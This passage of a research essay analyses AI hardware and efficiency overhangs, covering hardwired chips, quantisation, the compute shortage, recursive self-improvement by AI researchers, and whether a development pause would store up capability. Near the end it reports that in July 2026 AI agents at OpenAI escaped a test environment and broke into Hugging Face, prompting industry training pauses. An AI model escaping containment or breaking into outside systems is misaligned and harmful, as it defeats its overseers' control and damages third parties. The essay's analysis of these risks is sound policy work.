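| Groq | Models that fit its on-chip memory | about 600 | Artificial Analysis, by Taalas's account |
| Cerebras | Models that fit its on-chip memory | 1,800–2,000 | Artificial Analysis, by Taalas's account, and Willison |
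| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B only | about 17,000 | Taalas |

The Groq figure comes from The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, and the H200 figure follows from Taalas's claim to be 74 times faster. The trade news site CNX Software (2026) reports that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as the Cerebras chip and uses a tenth of the power, but these also appear to be the company's claims. AI Central found no independent tests three weeks after the launch. In *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, Willison (2026) wrote that Taalas's public demonstration was so fast that a video of it would look more like a screenshot. His account confirms that the chip is very fast, but it isn't a measurement of the chip's speed.

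The HC1's model is also worse than the original. Taalas stored the parameters as a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers and admits to "some quality degradations", without saying how large they are. It plans to use standard 4-bit numbers in its next generation of chips.

Comparing speeds for a single user makes the HC1 look better than it would in a busy data centre. An H100 serving many users at once can generate about 2,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. In proportion to model size, that would be about 17,500 with an 8-billion-parameter model. If the HC1's total output is 17,000 tokens a second, it generates about as much text as an H100, using about 200 watts instead of 700. The HC1 can give all of that output to one user, which would be useful for long chains of reasoning that have to happen in order.

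Chip size is another limit. Taalas lists the HC1 at 815 square millimetres, about as large as an ordinary chip can be. At the same density, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fill 200 such chips.

### Design time and obsolescence

Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, 19 months before the HC1. In between, DeepSeek retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the output of its R1 model and published the result, which was far better at maths. GPU owners could download it the day it came out, but HC1 owners can only add adapters to the model they have because they can't replace its parameters.

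Later models should take less time, since the HC1 was Taalas's first chip. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) puts the time from finished model to chip design at two months. According to *Ankhdjet*, changing the model affects only two of the chip's metal layers. This saves money because a factory prints each layer through its own photomask, a very expensive stencil. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates that building a 120-billion-parameter model into chips in the obvious way would take at least $6 billion of photomasks. Putting the parameters in the wiring would let all the chips share 60 of their 70 masks and cut the cost by a factor of 112, to about $54 million. Nobody has yet built the chip the paper proposes.

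The chip maker AMD (2026) considered the technology promising enough to buy Taalas. It completed the purchase in November 2026, and *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) puts the price at up to $2.9 billion, almost half of it conditional. But AMD intends to use these chips alongside its GPUs, and *AMD-Aktie* (2026) notes that the company has given no date for a product. AMD has a similar arrangement with Cerebras, in which AMD's GPUs process the prompts and Cerebras's chips generate the answers. Combining chips this way lets customers use a specialised chip for the step it does best without depending on it for everything.

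### The hardware lottery

Specialised chips also influence which models researchers invent. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that some ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, while better ones may look like failures. For example, researchers had most of the methods needed for neural networks by 1989, but the processors of the time were bad at doing many multiplications at once. Neural networks became widely successful only after people discovered that graphics chips (GPUs), designed for video games, were good at it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later other researchers did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

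For a few years, then, the world's gaming computers were a hardware overhang that hardly anybody had noticed. It existed because the chips were flexible enough for a use their designers hadn't planned. Chips that do only one thing are less likely to have such uses. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an alternative design for recognising images that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. She also notes that a new chip typically takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so few people will build one to test an unpopular idea. DeepSeek's logarithmic number format failed for much the same reason.

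The hardware lottery makes it hard to estimate an efficiency overhang from experiments on present chips. A method that is slow on a GPU may be inferior, or it may only need different circuits. In the second case the gain is real, but existing GPUs can't provide it.

### Data centres under other training methods

A company that spends $50 billion on GPUs is betting that training will continue to suit those chips. In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, Gwern considers two ways training might change, one of which is that developers start to train mostly on the results of search. Large data centres would still work well, but their owners might have paid 20% too much for fast connections that search doesn't need, and smaller competitors could pool scattered machines to do the same work.

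The highly serial kind of training described earlier would be much worse for competitors using GPUs. It might come from an optimiser that learns more from each step but is hard to divide among chips, or from a new model design that has to process its training text in order. Training time would then depend on how fast one machine can complete a step. Suppose a special chip takes 1 millisecond per step and a GPU takes 50. If the leader trains for half a year, a competitor with GPUs would need 25 years to do the same training.

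Gwern thinks Cerebras's chip would suit such training best. His evidence is the company's own example of solving equations, where each step took 28 microseconds instead of about 2,000 on a cluster of ordinary processors. He calls this more than 200 times faster, but those figures give a factor of about 71, and the example didn't involve training a neural network. He thinks the scenario is unlikely, so instead of replacing the GPUs, he suggests that a company with $100 billion at stake spend upwards of $100 million on a hedge, such as options on future Cerebras chips.

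When such a training run ended on a handful of special chips, a million GPUs would be available to run the finished model. The scale-up overhang would be close to zero, while the copies overhang would be larger than any so far.

### Which of these gains are an overhang?

Chips that nobody has built yet are not part of a hardware overhang, which includes only capacity that already exists. Even if Taalas can design a chip in two months, the chip still has to be manufactured and installed, and the process starts again with each new generation of models. Such chips could make the world's hardware grow faster, but spare capacity can delay them, as it did at Google before 2013.

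New number formats can create an overhang, but its size depends on the chip. On a V100, 4-bit parameters save memory and bandwidth but don't speed up arithmetic. An H100 can also do arithmetic twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16. According to Zhao and colleagues, no open large model used this in training until DeepSeek-V3, about two years after the chip went on sale. Closed laboratories may have done so earlier. Owners of Blackwell chips who still train in 16 bits could perhaps finish up to twice as fast by training in 4 bits, with a small loss of quality.

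Phones may be the largest stock of unused hardware. Microsoft's *Advances to low-bit quantization enable LLMs on edge devices* presents quantisation as a way to run language models on phones and laptops. In *Compressing an 11B VLM to 2.7-bit weights for Arm mobile CPUs*, Bhoot (2026) describes an 11-billion-parameter model for phones with ordinary Arm processors. Its parameters would take up 22 gigabytes at 16 bits, but only about 3.7 at 2.7 bits. Arm designs the processors and so has an interest in the result, and a model of this size is far less capable than the leading ones. Still, people can download a model in the new format to phones they already own.

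Large data centres have less to gain, because their operators have already made most of the savings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, stores most of its experts in a 4-bit format. Going from 4.5 bits per parameter to 2.7, if that didn't degrade the model too much, would cut the memory the experts need by a factor of 1.7, but it would save no arithmetic on today's GPUs.

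## Do these gains arrive as a sudden jump?

Suppose distillation lets the same hardware run ten times as many copies of a model, quantisation three times as many and better kernels 1.4 times as many. If these gains multiplied, a developer that made all three in one week could run 42 copies the next week for every one it runs today. The real total would be much smaller, and so far gains like these have taken years to arrive.

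### Do the gains multiply?

Gains multiply only if each one applies to all the work that remains after the others. Distillation rarely meets this condition, because the teacher still has to do the hard tasks. If those are a fifth of the work, as in the earlier example, a student that needs a tenth of the compute gives a gain of only 3.6 times. The threefold gain from quantisation comes from moving less data, so it helps only while the chips are waiting for parameters. If they spend half their time that way, Amdahl's law reduces the gain to 1.5 times. A kernel that makes attention 1.4 times faster speeds up the whole computation by a factor of about 1.1 if attention takes a third of the time. The product of the three gains is now about 6. These shares are only illustrative, but any realistic ones would shrink the total.

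Two methods can also compete for the same idle capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips would serve Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. For each request, the model reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000. Reading keeps the arithmetic units busy, but during writing they often wait for data. Operators can use this idle time to start reading the next batch of requests or to check several drafted tokens at once through speculative decoding. The table applies Epoch AI's idealised formulas to a batch of 870 requests and assumes that speculative decoding makes writing three times faster.

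| Method | Time for the batch |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.2 seconds |
| Reading the next batch early | 1.3 seconds |
| Speculative decoding | 1.3 seconds |
| Both | 1.3 seconds at best |

Either method alone makes the rack about 1.7 times faster. Adding the other gives no further gain, because the arithmetic units already have no idle time left, so the combined speedup falls short of the 2.8 times predicted by multiplying the two gains. With smaller batches, the second method would still add some speed.

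Leading developers also have many of these gains already. Epoch AI's calculation starts from 4-bit parameters, and Epoch thinks most large providers probably use speculative decoding. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stores most of its experts in 4 bits, and the best attention kernels run at over 70% of a chip's peak. For a company in this position, current costs already include most of the factors of 3 and 1.4. If the company also sells a distilled version of its model, they include part of the factor of 10 too.

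Occasionally two gains are worth more together than apart, as with the new solvers and the new computer in the SAT experiment. But in the experiments on small transformer language models described earlier, the combined gain was much smaller than the product of the individual gains.

### Converting efficiency into time

One way to judge an efficiency gain is by how long hardware growth would take to provide the same gain. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, a one-off gain of G equals ln G ÷ ln g years of growth. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a tenfold gain equals 2.30 ÷ 1.61, or about 1.4 years. For running models, a better growth rate to use is 3.4 times a year, which Epoch AI estimates for the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size.

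| One-off gain | Time at 5× a year | Time at 3.4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2.5 months | 3 months |
| 6× | 13 months | 18 months |
| 10× | 17 months | 23 months |
| 42× | 2.3 years | 3.1 years |

A tenfold gain in training efficiency that arrived in a single week would put a developer almost a year and a half ahead of schedule, which is a big lead in a close race between companies. After this one-time gain, growth would return to its old rate. If the same gain were spread over 17 months, the developer's effective compute would grow 25-fold a year during that time instead of fivefold, which is very fast but not a jump.

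Even this comparison overstates the gain, because software improves every year too. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, which is near the middle of the estimates given earlier, a tenfold gain is about two years of ordinary progress, and only the part that comes early counts as a jump. Competitors can also copy the improvement. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

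### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

The price of a fixed level of capability reflects all the efficiency gains that have reached customers, along with cheaper chips and stronger competition. Estimates of how fast it falls differ widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI's price was falling by a factor of 13 a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that it fell by only about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7.

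Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different prices. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark on the models that offered the best performance for their price, so a model that writes more tokens counts as more expensive. Zhu estimated how list prices per token depend on capability across all the models on sale, including many that a careful buyer would never choose. Prices fall faster for someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model than they do across the market as a whole.

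The result also depends on the level of capability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Zhu's figure has a 95% interval from 10% to 59% a year, and other reasonable ways of measuring capability give central estimates between 29% and 59%. Zhu's data don't show whether the price of a completed task rose or fell.

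To separate better software from other causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models with published parameters. Anyone can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they attributed a gain of about threefold a year to algorithms, a category that includes distillation and better training data. At that rate, the 42-fold gain from the opening example would take about three and a half years.

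Prices don't fall smoothly, however. Zhu found that companies rarely cut the price of an existing model, so nearly all of the fall comes when new models go on sale. Two months accounted for half of the total change between January 2025 and July 2026. The price at constant quality dropped by about 14% in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data, and by about 21% in September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did. It didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. These drops were sudden, but even the largest was far smaller than the 90% drop that a tenfold gain would have produced.

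A single customer can save much more by switching models. By May 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored about as high as GPT-5 had the previous August on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. It cost $4 per million output tokens, less than a seventh of the price of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5, which scored eight points higher. Part of the price difference is probably profit. Epoch AI guesses that half of what OpenAI charges is gross margin, while Kimi's price is close to cost.

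Meanwhile, the best models have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks grows by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. Redwood Research attributes rising costs per task to longer tasks, and estimates that the leading models still cost about 3% as much as a person on the longest tasks they complete with a 50% success rate. Longer tasks can't explain the rise on a fixed benchmark, where the questions stay the same length. In both cases, developers and customers spend the savings on harder problems instead of leaving chips unused.

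### Are AI chips idle?

A better model could make a bigger difference on its first day if many chips were idle when it arrived. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. These 3.4 million chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

| Tokens to read per request | Output tokens per second |
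|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Nobody publishes total demand, so Epoch AI used rough substitutes. For example, it estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as Meta's employees do on average, or as much as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could easily supply that many when processing short texts, but might supply far fewer than needed when processing the long texts that coding agents work with.

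Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply, by about 10 times a year compared with 3.4. At those rates, a fivefold surplus would disappear in about a year and a half. Epoch AI calls its figures highly uncertain, partly because nobody knows how large the models behind current demand are. The estimate also counts every chip as serving customers, although developers need many of them for training.

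Prices suggest that little surplus was left by spring 2026. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that the price of renting an H100 had risen about 30% since November 2025. Nvidia launched that chip in 2022, and old chips normally get cheaper, so customers must have been unable to find newer ones. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, the hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months. Over about six months, use of OpenAI's programming interface grew from 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute, and Anthropic began limiting its customers' use at busy times.

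More efficient software had not relieved the shortage. Vlad Galabov, an analyst quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026), said agents increase demand because one task can trigger many calls to a model. Supply responds slowly. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and that customers still wanted more. TSMC's chief executive says a new factory takes two to three years to build. In November 2026, a summary on Epoch AI's *Publications* page still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply.

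The opinion article *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026) makes the opposite claim about ordinary companies, contrasting their unused chips with start-ups that can't get any. A percentage in a headline is much weaker evidence than rental prices, but both could be right. A company might buy GPUs for a project that needs them for a few hours a week, and be unwilling to let strangers use machines connected to its private data. If so, there is a copies overhang on those chips, since their owners could download a model and run it. The chips would be little use for a large training run, because they sit in many separate buildings without fast connections.

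A chip can also be fully rented and still waste most of its capacity. When Epoch AI compared its formulas with real tests, the formulas fitted best when they assumed the chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure includes delays in sending data between chips. A shortage rules out a large pool of unrented chips, and with it most of the scale-up overhang. But an efficiency overhang can still exist on chips that are busy all day, and high rents give their users a stronger reason to look for it.

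### Moving chips to a new model

When nearly every chip is busy, a developer with a better model has to take chips from something else, unless the new model replaces the old one for the same customers. Loading the new model onto the chips is quick. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and a GB200 rack has 13,400 gigabytes of memory, so one rack could hold both the old model and a new one of similar size during the change.

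However, a developer that wants a huge AI workforce for its own projects has to stop serving some of its customers. OpenAI did this on a small scale in March 2026, when it shut down its video generator, Sora. Hindustan Times reports that one reason was to free computing power for coding and business products that would use a new model, code-named Spud. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "very tough trades" over projects the company was not pursuing because it lacked compute.

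If half of a company's chips serve customers, moving them all to research would only double its research compute, which equals about five months of growth at fivefold a year. It would also end the revenue that pays for the chips. Investors or a government might cover the loss for a while if they believed the new model was valuable enough.

The leading laboratories don't yet use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. To get more of it, a laboratory would have to outbid the current users. Renting 100,000 Blackwell chips for 90 days at $4.08 an hour each would cost about $880 million, and such a large order would push the price up. Long contracts also keep chips off the market. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, now asks smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one.

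### AI systems that do the efficiency research

The strongest case for a sudden jump is that AI systems might take over the search for efficiency. People have found these gains slowly because few engineers have the skills. A developer with 100,000 copies of an AI system as good as those engineers could work on kernels, number formats, distillation and architectures at the same time. The copies might not need many new ideas, since most of the gain in the nanoGPT speedrun came from existing research. Each improvement would also let the same chips run more copies, which could look for further improvements.

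Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this loop would speed up by itself. They measure how strongly the rate of improvement responds to the level of efficiency already reached:

total response = a + b × c

Here a is the direct effect of past progress on further progress, which is small if the remaining ideas are hard to find. The number c is the percentage by which capability rises when training becomes 1% more efficient, and b is the percentage by which research speeds up when capability rises by 1%. The threshold is 1 because each doubling of efficiency requires twice as large an improvement as the one before, so the interval between doublings stays the same only if researchers also make improvements twice as fast.

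For example, if a is 0.5, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the total is 0.9. Progress continues, but its growth rate declines unless the developer adds people or chips. If better AI raises b to 1.2, the total becomes 1.1, and progress accelerates with the same people and chips. AI systems could therefore do all of the research without accelerating progress, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

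Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to make AI research 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has made it about 9% more productive. An eight-point gain, the gap between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, would make research about twice as productive at 9% a point and about three times as productive at 15%. The 9% estimate is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may be wrong, and it has been rising, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

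How sudden the gains would feel depends on how long each turn of the feedback loop takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model, along with the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of further progress. If every turn makes research 1.5 times as productive, six-month turns make it 2.25 times as productive after a year, while one-month turns make it about 130 times as productive. A faster kernel can help the AI researchers within days, but a better training recipe helps them only after somebody has trained a new model with it.

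The main objection is that AIs doing research would run out of chips for experiments. If a project needs 20 days of thinking and programming and 10 days of training runs, making the thinking and programming ten times faster shortens it from 30 days to 12. Even if they were instant, the project would still take 10 days. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a question of how far AI ability can substitute for experimental compute. They also list human judgement, training data and the compute that runs the AI researchers as possible bottlenecks. Revenue from better AI could pay for more chips, but those take years to arrive.

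Research on 4-bit training shows how tightly the supply of chips could limit testing. The ranking of different methods settled only after well over 150 billion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²¹ operations, or about 5,000 hours on a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. A cluster of 24,000 such chips could run about 115 of these tests a day, however many ideas its AI researchers had. Any chips used to run the AI researchers would not be available for tests.

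People who expect a jump can reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ideas, stop failures early and learn more from small models. Efficiency gains also raise the limit on experiments. Halving the compute needed for training would allow 230 tests a day. It is unknown how much these effects would help. Some of the largest past gains, such as the move to transformers, grew with scale, so a small test would have understated them.

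Present AI systems don't seem capable enough to show whether these gains arrive as a sudden jump. In October 2026, Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research and development. A month later, it tested six models, including the two that led its index, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

If AI researchers become good enough, the first gains will probably be those that need no long training run. A program can test a new kernel in minutes, and engineers can try a number format on a finished model within hours. But the limits on utilisation and number formats described earlier cap these gains at a low level. A leading laboratory could plausibly gain two- to fourfold within weeks, equal to five to ten months of growth at fivefold a year. Small groups with untuned code could gain more. A tenfold jump at a leading laboratory would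 probably require its AI researchers to find a much better architecture or training method and predict from small experiments that it would work at large scale.

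## Would a pause in AI development build up an overhang?

Some people oppose a pause in AI development because they expect it to build up an overhang. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) to defend building AGI soon. He thought progress would probably be slower after an early AGI because there would be less of a "compute overhang", giving people more time to solve safety problems and adapt. Readers disagreed about what he meant by the term. Some thought he was worried that ten more years of better chips would let AGI run on a laptop. Others thought he meant how much an early AGI could improve its own algorithms.

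The argument against a pause has four steps:

1. A government or an international agreement stops developers from training larger models.
2. Chipmakers keep producing more and better chips, and researchers keep finding better algorithms.
3. The pause ends, and developers quickly use everything that has accumulated.
4. AI capability leaps to where it would have been without the pause, or beyond, so society has little time to adjust.

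The accumulated chips would be an overhang in the scale-up sense, and the accumulated algorithms would be one in the efficiency sense.

### The size of the overhang

If usable hardware grows by a factor of g each year, developers will have g^t times as much after a pause of t years. With g = 2.5 and a two-year pause, that is 2.5², or about six times as much.

Better algorithms would add to this. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If that continued during the pause, the total would be (2.5 × 3.5)², or about 77. If the pause made each hardware and algorithmic gain take twice as long, the total would be only about 9. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether step 2 is right.

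Some estimates are much higher. In a discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk*, a commenter calculated that the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause. The commenter assumed three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, because Nvidia's RTX 4090 was four times as good at inference as the 3090. But those two chips came out about two years apart, and at that rate three years would give a factor of 8.

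### Would the supply of chips keep growing?

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger points out that AI is a major market for GPUs and the only market for Google's TPUs. If large training runs were illegal, chipmakers might sell fewer chips and spend less on improving them.

When the total capacity of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, each year's new chips add 1.5 times the capacity of all the existing ones. If a pause halved those additions, total capacity would grow 1.75-fold a year, and a two-year pause would leave an overhang of about threefold instead of sixfold.

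Investment plans can change quickly when expected revenue does. According to Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026), OpenAI and Oracle abandoned nearly a gigawatt of planned capacity at a data centre in Texas after OpenAI's cash-flow forecasts changed. A ban on larger models would probably change many such forecasts.

During a pause, developers could still use chips to serve customers. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* (2026) argues that a slowdown would threaten only one of the two main sources of demand for computing, because people would keep adopting existing models. Invesco manages investments, so it has an interest in reassuring its clients, but the chip shortage of 2026 supports its argument. If a pause had freed chips from training that year, customers would probably have rented many of them.

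The length of the pause matters too. Chip factories take years to build, so most of the chips delivered during a two-year pause would come from factories that already existed or were under construction. A pause of five or ten years would give falling demand much more time to reduce supply.

### Would algorithms keep improving?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection, raised earlier, that research on algorithms needs chips for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes a similar dependence, so in its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Because some of the largest past algorithmic gains increased with scale, researchers might invent something comparable during a pause but be unable to confirm that it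 worked.

But a pause that stopped only the largest runs would free many chips for smaller ones. A single run of 10²⁶ operations takes as much compute as about 14,000 of the 150-billion-token tests described earlier, so algorithmic progress might continue at close to its usual rate. If the pause covered all AI research, only the hardware would improve.

Unused software efficiency could matter more than the supply of chips. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats it as the strongest influence on how fast capability rises during an AI takeoff. A narrow pause would let this overhang grow, although developers could use much of it only after a new training run.

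### Catching up

In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of AI progress after a pause. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers return to it when the pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

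He suggests asking how much weaker a model of GPT-4's size would have been if it had been trained in 2018. If algorithms improved by a factor of 2.8 a year, the estimate given earlier for 2012 to 2023, then five years of progress before GPT-4's release had the same effect as increasing compute about 170 times. The 2018 model would have been much weaker, so extra chips alone cannot replace years of research.

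Even with normal growth in hardware, developers might not fully catch up after a pause. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so without a pause, the largest run would be 25 times larger after two years. The sixfold hardware overhang in the example equals only about 14 months of that growth, which would leave developers ten months behind.

Laboratories could close the gap by using a larger share of their chips for training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that the leading laboratories could keep up fivefold growth for another one to two years this way, even if their total supply of chips grew more slowly. But they would have missed two years of practice. Stein-Perlman notes that a training run of 10²⁸ operations will go better if the laboratory did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, investment,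 talented staff and useful data, and they help researchers build the next models. A pause would reduce all of these, making a full recovery less likely.

It would be even harder for AI to surpass the level it would have reached without a pause, because that world would have at least as many chips and more experience with large models. Researchers could do it only if the pause made them more productive, for example by moving people from large training runs to work on algorithms. Stein-Perlman doubts that laboratories can substitute one kind of work for the other so easily.

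Progress after a pause can be unusually fast without catching up to where it would have been. One commenter on Heninger's search imagines a pause from 2030 to 2035. In this scenario, AI is less advanced in 2040 than it would have been without the pause, but the year after the pause could bring much faster change than any year would have otherwise. People who want time to adapt have reason to worry about that speed, even if the pause delays every level of capability.

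### How the pause ends

A leap also requires the restrictions to end suddenly. Stein-Perlman lists several ways this could happen: the policy might expire, a court might strike it down, or a rival country's progress might alarm the government into repealing it. Companies might also find a way around it. He suggests gradually raising a limit on training compute instead of ending it on a fixed date. If the limit rose about as fast as hardware improved, little extra capacity would accumulate.

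Heninger thinks most bans would not end so abruptly. The coalition that passed a ban usually still exists when the ban is due to expire, and the industry that opposes it may have less money and influence by then. When bans end, some restrictions often remain. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference at Asilomar the next year, and the field is still more regulated than it was before 1974.

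Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what timing of AI development would be best for people alive now. He lists an overhang among the possible harms of a pause because it could lead to explosive advances in a world with little experience of weaker systems, which would be riskier than steady progress. Under many of the assumptions he tests, though, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. The overhang from such a pause would mainly be in the number of copies of the system that could run. If hardware grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, a six-month wait would allow about 1.6 times as many copies.

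In reply, one reader argued that a pause followed by an explosion would be a failed pause. A successful pause, the reader said, would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would last until people agreed that continuing was safe. This answers the overhang argument if the pause is that strict, but such a pause would be much harder to negotiate and enforce than a limit on large training runs.

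*Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that people use the term for different claims. An overhang might make a pause harmful overall, or only less useful than its supporters expect. If a two-year pause left developers ten months behind where they would otherwise have been, most of the delay would be gone, but the pause wouldn't necessarily have done harm.

### Overhangs in other technologies

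Heninger looked for historical examples of an overhang in 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries. He examined several hundred graphs for a period of steady growth, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth driven by better inputs, but found no good example.

The land speed record came closest to an overhang. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet. Private buyers couldn't easily get jet engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and record speeds rose very quickly for two years. They still didn't reach the pre-war trend, and another pause followed. Few people were trying to break the record, so people working on a more important technology might have adopted jets sooner.

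Optical cables fit the pattern better, since progress paused and then fully returned to the trend. But the cause was technical, because the next generation of cables needed three changes to work at the same time. The pause in legal US alcohol production had an outside cause, the ban from 1920 to 1933, and brewing and distilling continued in other countries. Heninger couldn't find reliable prices, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

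He also considers nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter regulation reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules could make new reactors ten times cheaper. If the cost could fall to where the old trend would have taken it by now, they should expect reactors to become a million times cheaper.

A commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as a counterexample. The treaties limited warships until 1936 while aircraft kept improving. By the commenter's count, which gives small carriers less weight, the US Navy's carrier fleet grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger investigated and found a possible overhang for the US and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He also concluded that the data on total tonnage weren't accurate even to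 within a factor of two. The war itself better explains why a country would build so many ships.

Heninger concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause. His search is evidence against assuming a leap by default, but it is weaker than the number of graphs suggests because very few of those technologies had a pause that came from outside and then ended completely. A commenter at AI Impacts also argued that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not AI development stops. The land speed record is the closest match, since car racers bought almost none of the world's jet engines and had no effect on their development. The match is imperfect because AI developers buy a large share of the world's advanced chips and so may affect how chips develop.

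### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. By then he also thought developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, slowed other development and paused work on its next model, Astra, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the reinforcement-learning pause lasted two weeks and that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September. Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that outside testers had said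 they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of the company's riskier reinforcement learning.

These pauses were too short to test the overhang argument. If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by about 4% in two weeks and 11% in six. An effect that small would be very hard to detect in a new model's results. Other companies also kept training, and chipmakers had no reason to change their plans. Astra's release soon after the pause isn't evidence of a leap, because OpenAI had started developing it beforehand.

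The pauses do show that a company can resume work quickly when the decision is its own, and that it faces pressure to do so. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow development. In it, they acknowledged that competition prevents any one laboratory from stopping alone.

### Moving chips to other work

Developers could slow down without leaving chips unused. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move much of their computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. They count any research that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer. Their example shows how one company's use of its chips might change:

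| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Companies would log what their chips were doing and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures every two weeks. They think additional checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

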